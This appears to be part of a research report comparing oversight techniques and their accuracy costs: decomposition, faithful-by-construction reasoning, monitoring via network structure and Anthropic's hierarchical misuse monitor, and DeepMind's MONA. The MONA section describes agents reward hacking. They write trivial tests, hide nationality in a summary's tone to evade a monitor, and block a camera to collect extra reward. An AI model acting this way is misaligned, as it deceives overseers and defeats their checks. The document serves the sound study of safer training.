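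Splitting the text caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues expected the same problem with mystery novels, where a detail matters only in hindsight, and with gradual developments such as growing resentment, where each sign is too small to be included in a chapter summary.

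The *Pride and Prejudice* mistake could also be hard for an overseer to catch. The method lets a person trace a claim in the final summary back to its source, but someone who traced the proposal would find a passage in which a man asks a woman to marry him, and might well conclude that the summary was right. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers use the lower-level summaries as an aid while still judging against the book, but their models could not hold enough text at once.

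The study can't show how much splitting the books reduced summary quality, because the gap between the model and human writers also reflects the general weakness of a 2021 model. The right comparison would be the same model trained to summarise whole books in one go, which Wu and colleagues thought was probably infeasible. Their models could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, while 200 passages of 600 tokens come to 120,000. So decomposition did not reduce accuracy relative to anything OpenAI could have built instead, unlike checkability training three years later, which was less accurate than an available alternative.

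Human feedback at the upper levels of the tree did not improve the results as hoped. Models trained only on the first section of the tree did about as well as those trained on all of it, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

### Anthropic's three ways of writing out reasoning

Anthropic's study had a different aim. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, wanted to know whether splitting a question makes the stated reasoning more faithful. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and changed only the prompt, so nobody trained the model to decompose questions. They compared three ways of reasoning:

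- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step and then picks an answer.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes a subquestion, answers it, writes the next, and so on. All of this happens in one context, meaning that the model can see the original question and everything it has written so far.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes subquestions, but answers each in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. A final step combines the answers.

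The test used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA (cut down to yes-or-no questions) and StrategyQA require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. For comparison, the researchers also had the model answer directly after seeing worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Factored decomposition |
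|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, with 18.2% wrong answers instead of 14.0%, nearly a third more. Decomposition in a single context was only 0.4 points less accurate, so almost all of the loss came from the fresh contexts rather than the question-and-answer format. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition did worse than answering directly.

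Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, so the researchers tested for faithfulness indirectly. In two tests, they cut the reasoning short or put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. They then checked whether the answer changed, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote. In the other two, they measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer or when every worked example in the prompt had the answer "A". The model never mentioned these biases in the reasoning they examined, so if a bias changed an answer, the reasoning left out a cause of that answer.

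| Test | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Share of answers that change after a planted mistake (higher is better) | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

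Factored decomposition did best on all four tests, although the small gain in the last row is probably noise. Decomposition in one context is harder to judge because it reacted far more than chain of thought to planted mistakes but was also easier to sway with a wrong suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ranked it between the other two by averaging the tests with equal weight, but a reader who cares most about hidden influences could reasonably rank it last. Decomposition in one context therefore lost almost no accuracy, but its gain in faithfulness is uncertain.

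### One question in separate contexts

One worked example of factored decomposition in Anthropic's prompts asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The options are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

1. The model sees the full question and writes three subquestions: who holds the record, who is the wife of [answer 1], and what is the maiden name of [answer 2].
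2. A fresh context receives the first subquestion and returns LeBron James.
3. The model fills in the name. Another fresh context receives "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" and returns Savannah James.
4. A third receives "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" and returns Brinson.
5. The model sees the original question, the options and the three pairs of subquestions and answers, and picks Brinson.

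A person can check each step in seconds, but the context in step 4 contains nothing about basketball, LeBron James or the four options. This does no harm if the wife is famous. If she had a common name and no public profile, the model would have to guess which woman the question meant, while a model working in one context could use the husband's name and the options to identify her. A mistake in step 2 would also go uncorrected. If that step returned Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who held the record until 2023, the later steps would give correct answers about the wrong man's wife.

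To guard against the loss of context, Anthropic instructed the model in its prompt never to write something like "the teacher" without explaining who the teacher was, and allowed it to answer "Unknown" in a fresh context. The model still sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, and then asked them again instead of fixing them.

A TruthfulQA question about when to watch out for vampires shows what this looks like in practice. The options were at night, in dark places, during the full moon, or not at all, because vampires aren't real. The model turned each subquestion into one about folklore. The fresh contexts returned that vampires don't exist according to folklore, that they are active at night, and that the phase of the moon affects them. A last subquestion put these facts together and asked when to watch out, and the answer came back "During a new moon". This wasn't one of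 the options, which that context couldn't see, and the final step settled on "dark places". (Decomposition in one context also got this wrong. The model wrote that vampires are fictional and then chose "at night".)

### How much the faithfulness gain is worth

Some of the gain may come from the wording of the prompts. In factored decomposition, the final prompt described the subanswers as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and included an instruction to defer to them, which the other two conditions lacked. A model instructed to trust the subanswers will naturally change its answer more often when they are wrong. I don't think this makes the result meaningless, because the subanswers still explain an answer that follows them, whatever made the model follow them. But a developer might get part of the benefit from the instruction alone, without fresh contexts and their drawbacks,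 and the study didn't test this.

Factored decomposition also left plenty of room for improvement. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the tampered reasoning contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only about a third of the answers changed with factored decomposition. The model still sees the original question in the final step, so it can ignore subanswers. Pipelines that compute the answer with an external solver prevent this.

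A further test, on sycophancy, shows how losing context can look like a gain in faithfulness. Users described their opinions and then asked a related question. The model disagreed with them 14.7% of the time under factored decomposition and 4.7% under chain of thought. An unbiased model would have disagreed half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count the result as evidence of faithfulness, because they concluded that the subquestions had probably just left out the user's views. Fresh contexts remove both misleading hints and useful information, so the loss of accuracy and the gain in faithfulness have largely the same cause.

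The study had no human readers, so it leaves open whether people would catch more errors with factored decomposition. Out of 1,000 answers, chain of thought gives 140 wrong ones and factored decomposition gives 182. If reviewers missed half of the chain-of-thought errors, 70 would remain. They would have to miss fewer than 39% of the errors in the factored version to leave fewer than that. That seems achievable because each step is short, but nobody has measured it.

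### What the companies did next

Wu and colleagues advised against deploying their summariser where accuracy matters, because it still made many mistakes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed training models to solve problems by decomposition, but were unsure whether this would shrink the trade-off. Both papers came out before any decision about products, so neither explains why the method was or wasn't adopted. Jan Leike, who managed the book-summarising project with Christiano, went on to work on checkability training, so he at least kept working on how to oversee difficult tasks, using a different method.

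The clearest case of adoption is in a different role, monitoring for misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. One model call summarises each interaction, and another summarises hundreds of those summaries, usually from a single user. A single request to click a button looks harmless, but thousands of them may reveal a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The final summary cites particular interactions, and a reviewer who suspects a violation reads those along with a random sample of others. When Anthropic's staff checked the first-level summaries against the original interactions, they found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm.

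This is a developer's own statement about a production system, the strongest of the four levels of evidence. But it describes using recursive summarisation to monitor customers, not using decomposition to help Claude answer them. Because the monitor runs alongside the model, it uses computation and reviewers' time but doesn't reduce Claude's accuracy, which probably made it much easier to adopt.

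Longer context windows removed the practical need to split books into sections. Anthropic's monitor summarises interactions in one pass, and these can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, more than most novels. A model that reads the whole chapter is much more likely to recognise an invitation to dance. But a labeller still needs 12 hours to read the book. Longer windows help the model do the task without helping a person check it, so they weakened the capability argument for decomposition but not the oversight argument.

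Reasoning models probably weakened the capability argument further. A model such as o3 can split up a problem on its own, detect a conflict between two parts, and go back, all in one context. Using fresh contexts would remove some of that ability, so the accuracy loss might now be larger than 4 points. It might also be smaller if a developer trained the model to write good subquestions, and results from the Claude 1.3 era don't show which is true. The faithfulness problem remains. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card has a section on "reasoning faithfulness with clues".

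### Ought and Elicit

The research nonprofit Ought worked on decomposition for longer. In 2018 its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, set out the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can break tasks down into small, mostly independent parts. Ought later released a software library for building systems that break tasks down using language models, and studied how a person can help a model split up questions about scientific papers. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from an AI safety course, summarises the case that Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made in 2022 for process supervision, in which people supervise the reasoning steps rather than optimising the whole system for its results.

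Ought built Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature that later became a separate company. Elicit is not a frontier developer, so its choices are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would accept. Its customers also have an unusually strong reason to want steps they can check, since a researcher has to be able to defend a claim about a paper. Some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile for customers who value checking that much.

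### Subagents

Current systems that split work between several copies of a model closely resemble factored decomposition. In Claude's Research feature, a lead agent plans the work and sends parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that each subagent explores one aspect of a question in its own context window and condenses what it finds for the lead agent.

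Anthropic says that multi-agent systems suit tasks with a lot of parallel work or more information than fits in one context window. It says they are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context, and gives most coding tasks as an example of work that doesn't divide well.

Anthropic's multi-agent Research system has a different purpose, however. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a design for faster and more thorough searches. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, a newsletter article, repeats Anthropic's figures that the system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test and uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may come from using more computation. Showing that decomposition no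 longer reduces accuracy would require a comparison at equal computation, which these figures don't provide.

Subagents bring back the structure of the 2023 method without its oversight goal. Factored decomposition made each part small enough for a person to check, whereas a subagent's part only has to be small enough for a model to do, and may involve a long search that nobody reads. The instructions and reports that agents exchange could still help a monitor, but only if the reports reflect what the subagents did and the lead agent's answer depends on them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were trying to secure both of these conditions.

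## Reasoning that is faithful by construction

Anthropic's decomposition study tested whether answers depended on the stated reasoning. A developer can also build the system so that only the stated reasoning can affect the answer, which researchers call reasoning that is faithful by construction. DeepMind published a design of this kind in 2022, and academic researchers published another in 2023. On problems that suited them, both often matched or beat ordinary chain of thought. Their main drawback was narrower coverage, because many questions don't come with a list of facts or translate into a program. Neither has a publicly confirmed use in a released model, though code execution and machine-checked proofs use part of the idea.

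### Keeping the question away from the answer

Call the question Q, the written reasoning R and the answer A. The two ways of reasoning differ in what the last step can read:

- chain of thought: A = f(Q, R)
- faithful by construction: A = g(R)

A model that reads both the question and its own reasoning can work out the answer from the question and ignore the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger, more capable ones. That makes sense if a capable model can answer easy questions without the steps.

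When the final step reads only R, the model cannot take this shortcut. Anthropic's factored decomposition still allowed it, because the final step also saw the original question.

The guarantee covers only the path from R to A. In both designs, how the model got from Q to R remains partly hidden.

### One model selects and another infers

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, give the system a question and a list of facts that contains everything needed to answer it, along with some irrelevant facts. The system then repeats three steps:

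1. A selection model reads the question and the list, and picks a few facts.
2. An inference model reads only those facts, without the question, and writes a new fact that follows from them.
3. The system adds the new fact to the list.

The system runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the last inference is its answer. In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The selection model picks "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", and the inference model concludes that lions are white. In the next round, the selection model picks that rule and "Greg is a lion", and the inference model concludes that Greg is white. The rule is a shaky generalisation from one lion, but a reader can see exactly where it came from. If the list also mentioned a green lion, the reader could see that the system had not picked it.

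When the selection model was free to write out the facts, it often made some up. Creswell and colleagues therefore had it score the facts already on the list and chose the highest-scoring one. A version with further training could refer to facts only by label, such as "sent 3".

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, set more exact conditions for the written reasoning. It is connected if every selected statement comes from the original list or from an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each inference also follows logically from the statements selected for it. The design guarantees connected reasoning, apart from occasional formatting failures, but only encourages valid reasoning. If the selection model picks two unrelated facts, the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion from them.

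They also added a model called the halter, which uses the question to determine after each round whether the system can answer yet. To answer a multiple-choice question, the halter then uses only the latest inference and the options. If the system runs out of rounds, it returns "Unknown".

To check that answers depended on the reasoning, Creswell and Shanahan swapped in facts from a different problem. A model they had trained to write a proof and then an answer still got 30% of the science questions right, while Selection-Inference got 9.4%. A lower score is better here, because a system that relies on its reasoning should do badly without the facts it needs.

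The selection model still reads the question, so it could reach an answer first and pick facts that lead to it. The inference model would then derive that answer. The record shows which facts the system used, but not why the selection model chose them.

### Results against ordinary reasoning

The 2022 papers do not show a simple loss of accuracy. Creswell and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on ten logic tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. The model answered 58.75% correctly with Selection-Inference and 41.32% with chain of thought. A model 40 times larger got 44.03% with chain of thought.

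Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which required an exact match with the expected answer. Without written reasoning, the small model scored 2.94% when it had to write the answer, but 57.31% when it only had to choose from a list. Chain of thought may have lost points in the same way.

Creswell and Shanahan's follow-up offers a better comparison. Its "Proof Only" baseline used the same halter, but one model wrote the whole proof with the question in view, so its reasoning wasn't faithful by construction. They tested both systems with and without a search that keeps several partial lines of reasoning, scores each possible next step and drops the weakest. ProofWriter consists of artificial logic puzzles and EntailmentBank of school science questions. The harder EntailmentBank task includes irrelevant facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

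| Test | Selection-Inference | Proof Only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, no search | 78.3 | 79.9 | −1.6 |
| EntailmentBank, no search | 72.4 | 78.5 | −6.1 |
| EntailmentBank with irrelevant facts, no search | 55.9 | 60.3 | −4.4 |
| ProofWriter, search | 88.1 | 85.4 | +2.7 |
| EntailmentBank, search | 83.2 | 82.9 | +0.3 |
| EntailmentBank with irrelevant facts, search | 72.9 | 76.2 | −3.3 |

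The faithful design lost about 4 points on average without search, but the average difference almost disappeared when search was added. Creswell and Shanahan concluded that their approach gives faithful reasoning "without compromising performance", which is fair for two of the three tests with search but not for the other comparisons in the table. Search recovered some of the lost accuracy by using more computation.

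The baseline was more accurate, but its proofs were less trustworthy. On the science questions with irrelevant facts, Proof Only with search made up facts in 40% of problems, while Selection-Inference made up none. A reviewer who relied on the proof would have good reason to give up 3.3 points of accuracy to avoid made-up facts.

### Turning a question into a program

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) replaced the last step with ordinary software. A language model translates the question into a program or a set of logical statements, and a deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, computes the answer. The solver can be a Python interpreter for arithmetic, a logic engine for questions that combine facts, or a planning program.

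Take this problem: Maya has 4 boxes of 12 pencils. She gives away 15 pencils and divides the rest equally between 3 bags. How many pencils are in each bag? The model might write:

```
# How many pencils does Maya start with?
start = 4 * 12
# How many are left after she gives some away?
left = start - 15
# How many go in each bag?
answer = left / 3
```

Python then computes 48, 33 and 11, so the language model never writes the 11 itself, and a wrong line of code changes the result. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model could write that 48 − 15 = 23 and still finish with the right answer, which would show that the answer hadn't come from that line.

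Lyu and colleagues reported that their method was more accurate than chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. The average gain was 4.4 points on maths word problems and 18.1 on logical inference. The gain in arithmetic is unsurprising, since language models of the time made calculation errors that Python avoids. The exception was StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on background facts that a solver does little to help the model recall.

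### Errors in the translation

A solver runs whatever program it receives. If the model writes `start + 15` in the pencil problem, Python returns 21 even though the sign is wrong. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies a similar method to logic puzzles, guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the problem is formulated correctly. Strictly, a program with the wrong sign is still a faithful account of where 21 came from, but it solves a different problem. A person can find this mistake quite easily by comparing the program with the question.

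Omissions in the translation into formal logic are harder to spot. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of asking whether Harry gains knowledge from reading *Walden*. The translation leaves out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, because everyone knows this, so the solver returns "uncertain". The survey also notes that GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to close its brackets, which stops a solver from running.

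A translation can also be correct but uninformative. Suppose the model works out the pencil problem internally and writes only `answer = 11`. Python prints 11, and the system meets the definition because the answer comes entirely from the stated program, but the program doesn't show how the model reached 11. The comments in the longer version aren't a reliable explanation either, because Python ignores them and they could describe something other than the code below them.

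Lyu and colleagues prompted the model with examples of step-by-step programs, so it had little reason to write a one-line program that only states the answer. Outcome-based training could encourage such programs, because rewarding correct results will favour them if the model is more reliable when it calculates internally. The developer would then need a further check that the program actually computes the answer.

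Researchers have found ways to reduce translation errors. LINC, a system described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), translates each question several times and takes the majority answer. *VeriTrans* (2026) adds a round-trip check, which turns the formal version back into ordinary language and compares it with the original. Both methods can catch a misread question, but neither explains why the model chose a particular translation.

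### Questions that don't fit

Selection-Inference needs a list of facts, and Creswell and Shanahan acknowledged that most real settings are unlikely to provide one. They hoped to add a retrieval system to find the facts. Its choices would need checking too, since leaving out one document with contrary evidence could change the answer.

Programs and logic can handle more kinds of questions, but not whether a contract clause is fair or which of two essays is better. The model could score each essay and let Python pick the higher score, but it would make the entire judgement when assigning the scores. Even problems that translate well can be too large for a solver, because the number of possibilities it has to search may grow exponentially with the problem's complexity.

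How much accuracy the developer loses depends on how it handles questions the method doesn't fit. If, to use invented numbers, the method fits 30% of users' questions and gets 94% of those right, while ordinary chain of thought gets 90% right on both those questions and the rest, then a system that uses chain of thought whenever the method doesn't fit answers 0.3 × 94 + 0.7 × 90 = 91.2% correctly. It loses no accuracy, but only 30% of its answers carry the guarantee. If the developer requires the guarantee for every answer and returns "Unknown" when the method doesn't fit, the system answers only about 28% of questions correctly.

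A company would choose the fallback. But most questions that call for judgement would then be left without a guarantee, and those are the hardest for a reviewer to check.

### Code as an optional tool

Neither of the DeepMind papers mentions use in a product. Creswell and colleagues wrote that such a system would need careful evaluation before anyone deployed it in fields like law or medicine. As of October 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have said publicly that it uses Selection-Inference in a released model, or why it doesn't. The lack of a public statement is the weakest of the four levels of evidence. The method in the papers relies on a supplied list of facts, which would be reason enough not to put it in a general assistant, whatever its accuracy.

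The idea of handing work to a solver did spread in a looser form, as many current assistants can write and run code while answering. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that recent models increasingly depend on such symbolic tools to get around the limits of pure language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*.

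When a model runs code, the program does produce the output. But the model decides whether to use code, can still see the question when it reads the output, and writes the final answer itself, so it can misreport or ignore the result. In the terms used above, the answer is again A = f(Q, R), with some reliable calculations included in R. An overseer with a log of the code can still rerun it and compare the result with the answer.

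Developers have reason to offer code execution because it makes models more capable, and they lose little flexibility because the model can skip it. They would have to give up that flexibility to restore the guarantee of faithfulness. DeepMind's AlphaProof had combined a neural network with symbolic software for olympiad problems. OpenAI's later gold-medal model reasoned in plain text for hours, without code or other tools, according to The Decoder. That result weakened the argument that developers need formal steps to get strong mathematical reasoning.

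### Machine-checked proofs at OpenAI

Formal proof is the stricter of the techniques that survived. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model states a theorem and writes a proof. A computer checks the proof step by step and rejects it if any step is invalid. An author can leave a gap only by marking it with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for.

OpenAI worked on reasoning that is faithful by construction years ago, with a system that wrote its proofs directly in Lean. In one proof, the system took the contrapositive of the statement, supplied 0 as the required example, and used a built-in Lean procedure for the arithmetic. The system solved a range of school-competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

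In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-open problems, which it described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model had produced them. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof.

A much larger release followed on 6 October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

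Lean is well suited to catching a sign error in a proof, but it can't check whether a theorem is new or important. The translation problem also applies here, since Lean will accept a valid proof of slightly the wrong theorem. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

A Lean proof also doesn't show how the model reasoned. The same Lean file can result whether the model tried a dozen approaches, guessed the result from a similar theorem, or found an argument in ordinary language and formalised it afterwards. Willison (2026) describes a document in the August release in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. The October release included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. Readers cannot compare the document or the summaries with the original reasoning.

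This may not matter much for a theorem, since a correct proof is correct however the model found it. It can matter more when a model recommends a drug trial or changes a company's security settings, because an overseer may need to know whether the model had some other aim. Unlike Selection-Inference, Lean doesn't restrict how the model searches for an answer before the check. The translator that Kim and Lee tested also leaves this search unrestricted and unchecked.

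OpenAI's statements about these releases are strong evidence that it uses formal proof to check some research results from an internal model, but they don't show that it checks ChatGPT's ordinary answers in a similar way.

### Monitoring through the network's structure

More recently, *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposed applying structural constraints inside the network. Watts and Sokol are concerned that models such as GPT-6 Astra can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so they want a signal that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

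Many large models are already mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. These sub-networks don't normally correspond to recognisable subjects. Watts and Sokol propose training some of them to hold particular dangerous capabilities, such as virology or hacking, and others to hold strategic skills, such as deception and long-term planning. A monitor would watch the router. Heavy use of the virology and deception sub-networks together could trigger a review, block certain actions or switch off those sub-networks.

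An overseer would learn roughly what kind of ability the model was using, but not what it concluded or why. Selection-Inference records much more, but this method would apply to any question. It could also fail undetected if a dangerous ability leaked into the shared parts of the network, where the model could use it without activating the labelled module.

Watts and Sokol have not built or tested the design. They cite a penalty of about 6% for selective gradient masking, a related method that confines chosen knowledge to one part of a network. Elsewhere they describe the downside of similar approaches as a few percentage points "in cost", so the 6% is probably extra computation rather than lost accuracy. They hope early experiments with their own design will show a performance gap of less than 10% against a standard model, and they expect developers to shrink it later. They write that developers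 probably won't adopt a design that meaningfully reduces capability. Theirs works best if it is built in from pretraining, so a company would have to commit to it before knowing how large the penalty is at full scale.

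## Myopic training on approval at Google DeepMind

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method for training AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. MONA gives an action no credit for later rewards and uses an overseer's judgement of the action instead. This removes the incentive to set up a reward hack several steps ahead, but the agent usually scores lower on the reward that the developer measures. Google DeepMind has not reported using MONA in a released model, and one of the researchers advised against using it on the systems of the time.

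### How later rewards shape earlier actions

Suppose an agent takes steps 1 to T and receives a reward r(t) at each step t. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step t to increase

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

so an action can earn credit for anything that happens after it. (Many versions give distant rewards less weight.) This is how a chess program learns to give up a piece for a win twenty moves later.

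Training each action on a sum that includes later rewards is also how an agent learns a multi-step reward hack, in which an early action does nothing useful but makes undeserved reward possible later. For example, an agent might disable a sensor at step 3 and collect reward for unfinished work at step 9. The reward at step 9 is part of the sum for step 3, so training reinforces disabling the sensor.

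Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replaced the sum with

r(t) + A(t)

where A(t) is the overseer's approval, a rating of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer can think far ahead when giving this rating, which makes it non-myopic, but doesn't check what the action actually leads to. The reward at step 9 no longer counts towards step 3, so disabling the sensor pays only if the overseer likes the look of it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack. It is enough that breaking a sensor looks less useful than getting on with the job.

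The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer can see the point of each step, but training doesn't encourage plans whose value shows up only in the results. In a formal model of incentives, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state and reward, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control later ones. A MONA agent can still arrive at a multi-step hack by accident.

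Rating actions by approval goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate highest instead of the one with the best predicted outcome. In a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, MONA co-author David Lindner said that Christiano's post already contained many of the relevant ideas. Lindner said his own team had worked out a specific version for language-model agents. Rohin Shah, another co-author, also traced the idea to Christiano.

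Lindner said that some people had used the term "process supervision", meaning feedback on each step, for exactly what MONA does. The term's meaning later drifted towards rewarding each step and then training on the total. Under that method, the first step still earns credit for the second step's reward, so training can still reinforce a set-up action. MONA changes how far back rewards travel, which is a separate choice from what the feedback evaluates. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods identical feedback and changed only whether rewards flowed back to earlier steps.

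### Easy tests and thorough tests

In this example, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer rates the tests, and the agent earns reward for the share of them its code passes. All the numbers below are invented.

| First action | Approval of the tests | Reward for the code | Total observed reward | Share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 60% |
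| Write tests that are too easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 20% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the easy tests because they earn an observed reward of 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the thorough ones. MONA trains the first step on approval alone, which is 0.8 for the thorough tests and 0.6 for the easy ones, so it reinforces the thorough tests. The MONA agent therefore ends with an observed reward of 1.4, an eighth less than the 1.6 it could have had.

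Whether MONA loses accuracy depends on the score used. Its observed reward is 0.2 lower, but it does 40 percentage points better on the hidden tests, which stand for what the developer really wanted. However, a developer with good hidden tests would probably train on them, and one without them would see only that MONA scored lower.

The loss can also be real. If the last column showed the second row's code passing 100% of the hidden tests, that row would describe a brilliant approach that the overseer underrates. MONA would still reject it, because nothing in the training signal distinguishes an unfamiliar good idea from a hack.

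The example also depends on the overseer rating thorough tests at least slightly higher than easy ones. If both kinds earned 0.7, MONA would not favour either, and the result would depend on the model's existing habits. Filan pressed Lindner on this because the overseer in the real experiment was instructed to rate tests for correctness, and an easy test can be correct. Lindner replied that the language model doing the rating probably also favoured comprehensive tests somewhat, much as a person would find trivial ones odd. He said that even with equal ratings, training would not push the agent towards easy tests. He acknowledged that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Some of MONA's success in this experiment may therefore come from a preference for thorough tests that was not part of the overseer's instructions.

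### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The experiment on test writing used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial language model. Google had already trained it heavily on coding, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A fixed copy of the same model rated each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem it covered. The rating had a tenth of the weight of the reward for code, so an agent trained on the total had a strong incentive to write tests that the code could easily pass.

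With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write easy tests. Lindner gave the example of a test with an empty list as input and zero as the correct answer, followed by a program that always returns zero. The agent earned more observed reward than the MONA agent but did worse on held-out tests. Both agents tried writing easy tests during training, but only the ordinary one learned to do it.

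The second environment was about hidden reasoning. An agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the applicant's nationality matched the rewarded decision every time, while their cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. A decision earned +1 if it matched and −1 if it didn't, so the best average reward without using nationality was

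0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent did much better than 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary for a Welsh applicant described her finances as sound, while the one for an English applicant described the same thin margin between income and expenses as a concern. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

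The researchers later noticed that in one run they had accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, yet the agent hid nationality even though it was rewarded for mentioning it. They suspected that earlier safety training had taught the model not to look biased, which would mean that an agent can learn to hide its reasoning without a monitor penalising it.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game with no language model. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step that didn't put a box in, with a limit of 50 steps. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent was meant to push in one box, but if it first blocked the camera with a box, it could get both into the hole and earn nearly twice as much.

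In the grid, the researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count towards an action. At a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did what they wanted, but it blocked the camera once the horizon was long enough to connect doing so with the extra box. Approval came from an artificial expert that always pushed in exactly one box, and the researchers added random errors to its ratings. The errors made the agent less competent at short horizons, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for this without leading the agent to block the camera again. Lindner told Filan that he had expected the errors to do much more damage.

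Random errors are a mild test, as Lindner also said. A human overseer's mistakes tend to be systematic, and an agent in training can find and exploit a consistent bias much more easily than random noise.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

MONA stops working if the approval depends on real results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan environment by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each application and using its final reward as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, the frozen copy picked it up, and the hack returned. This happened even though the overseer had no hidden motive and had not changed during training, because its approval depended on whether the hack worked.

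The paper therefore describes a range of ways to produce approval. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, since the overseer has to be able to complete the plan. The researchers expected it would often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent does next. A less safe option is to ask a prediction market, where a trader might notice that a summary hides the applicant's nationality and bet on a high reward without saying why. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rates the action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

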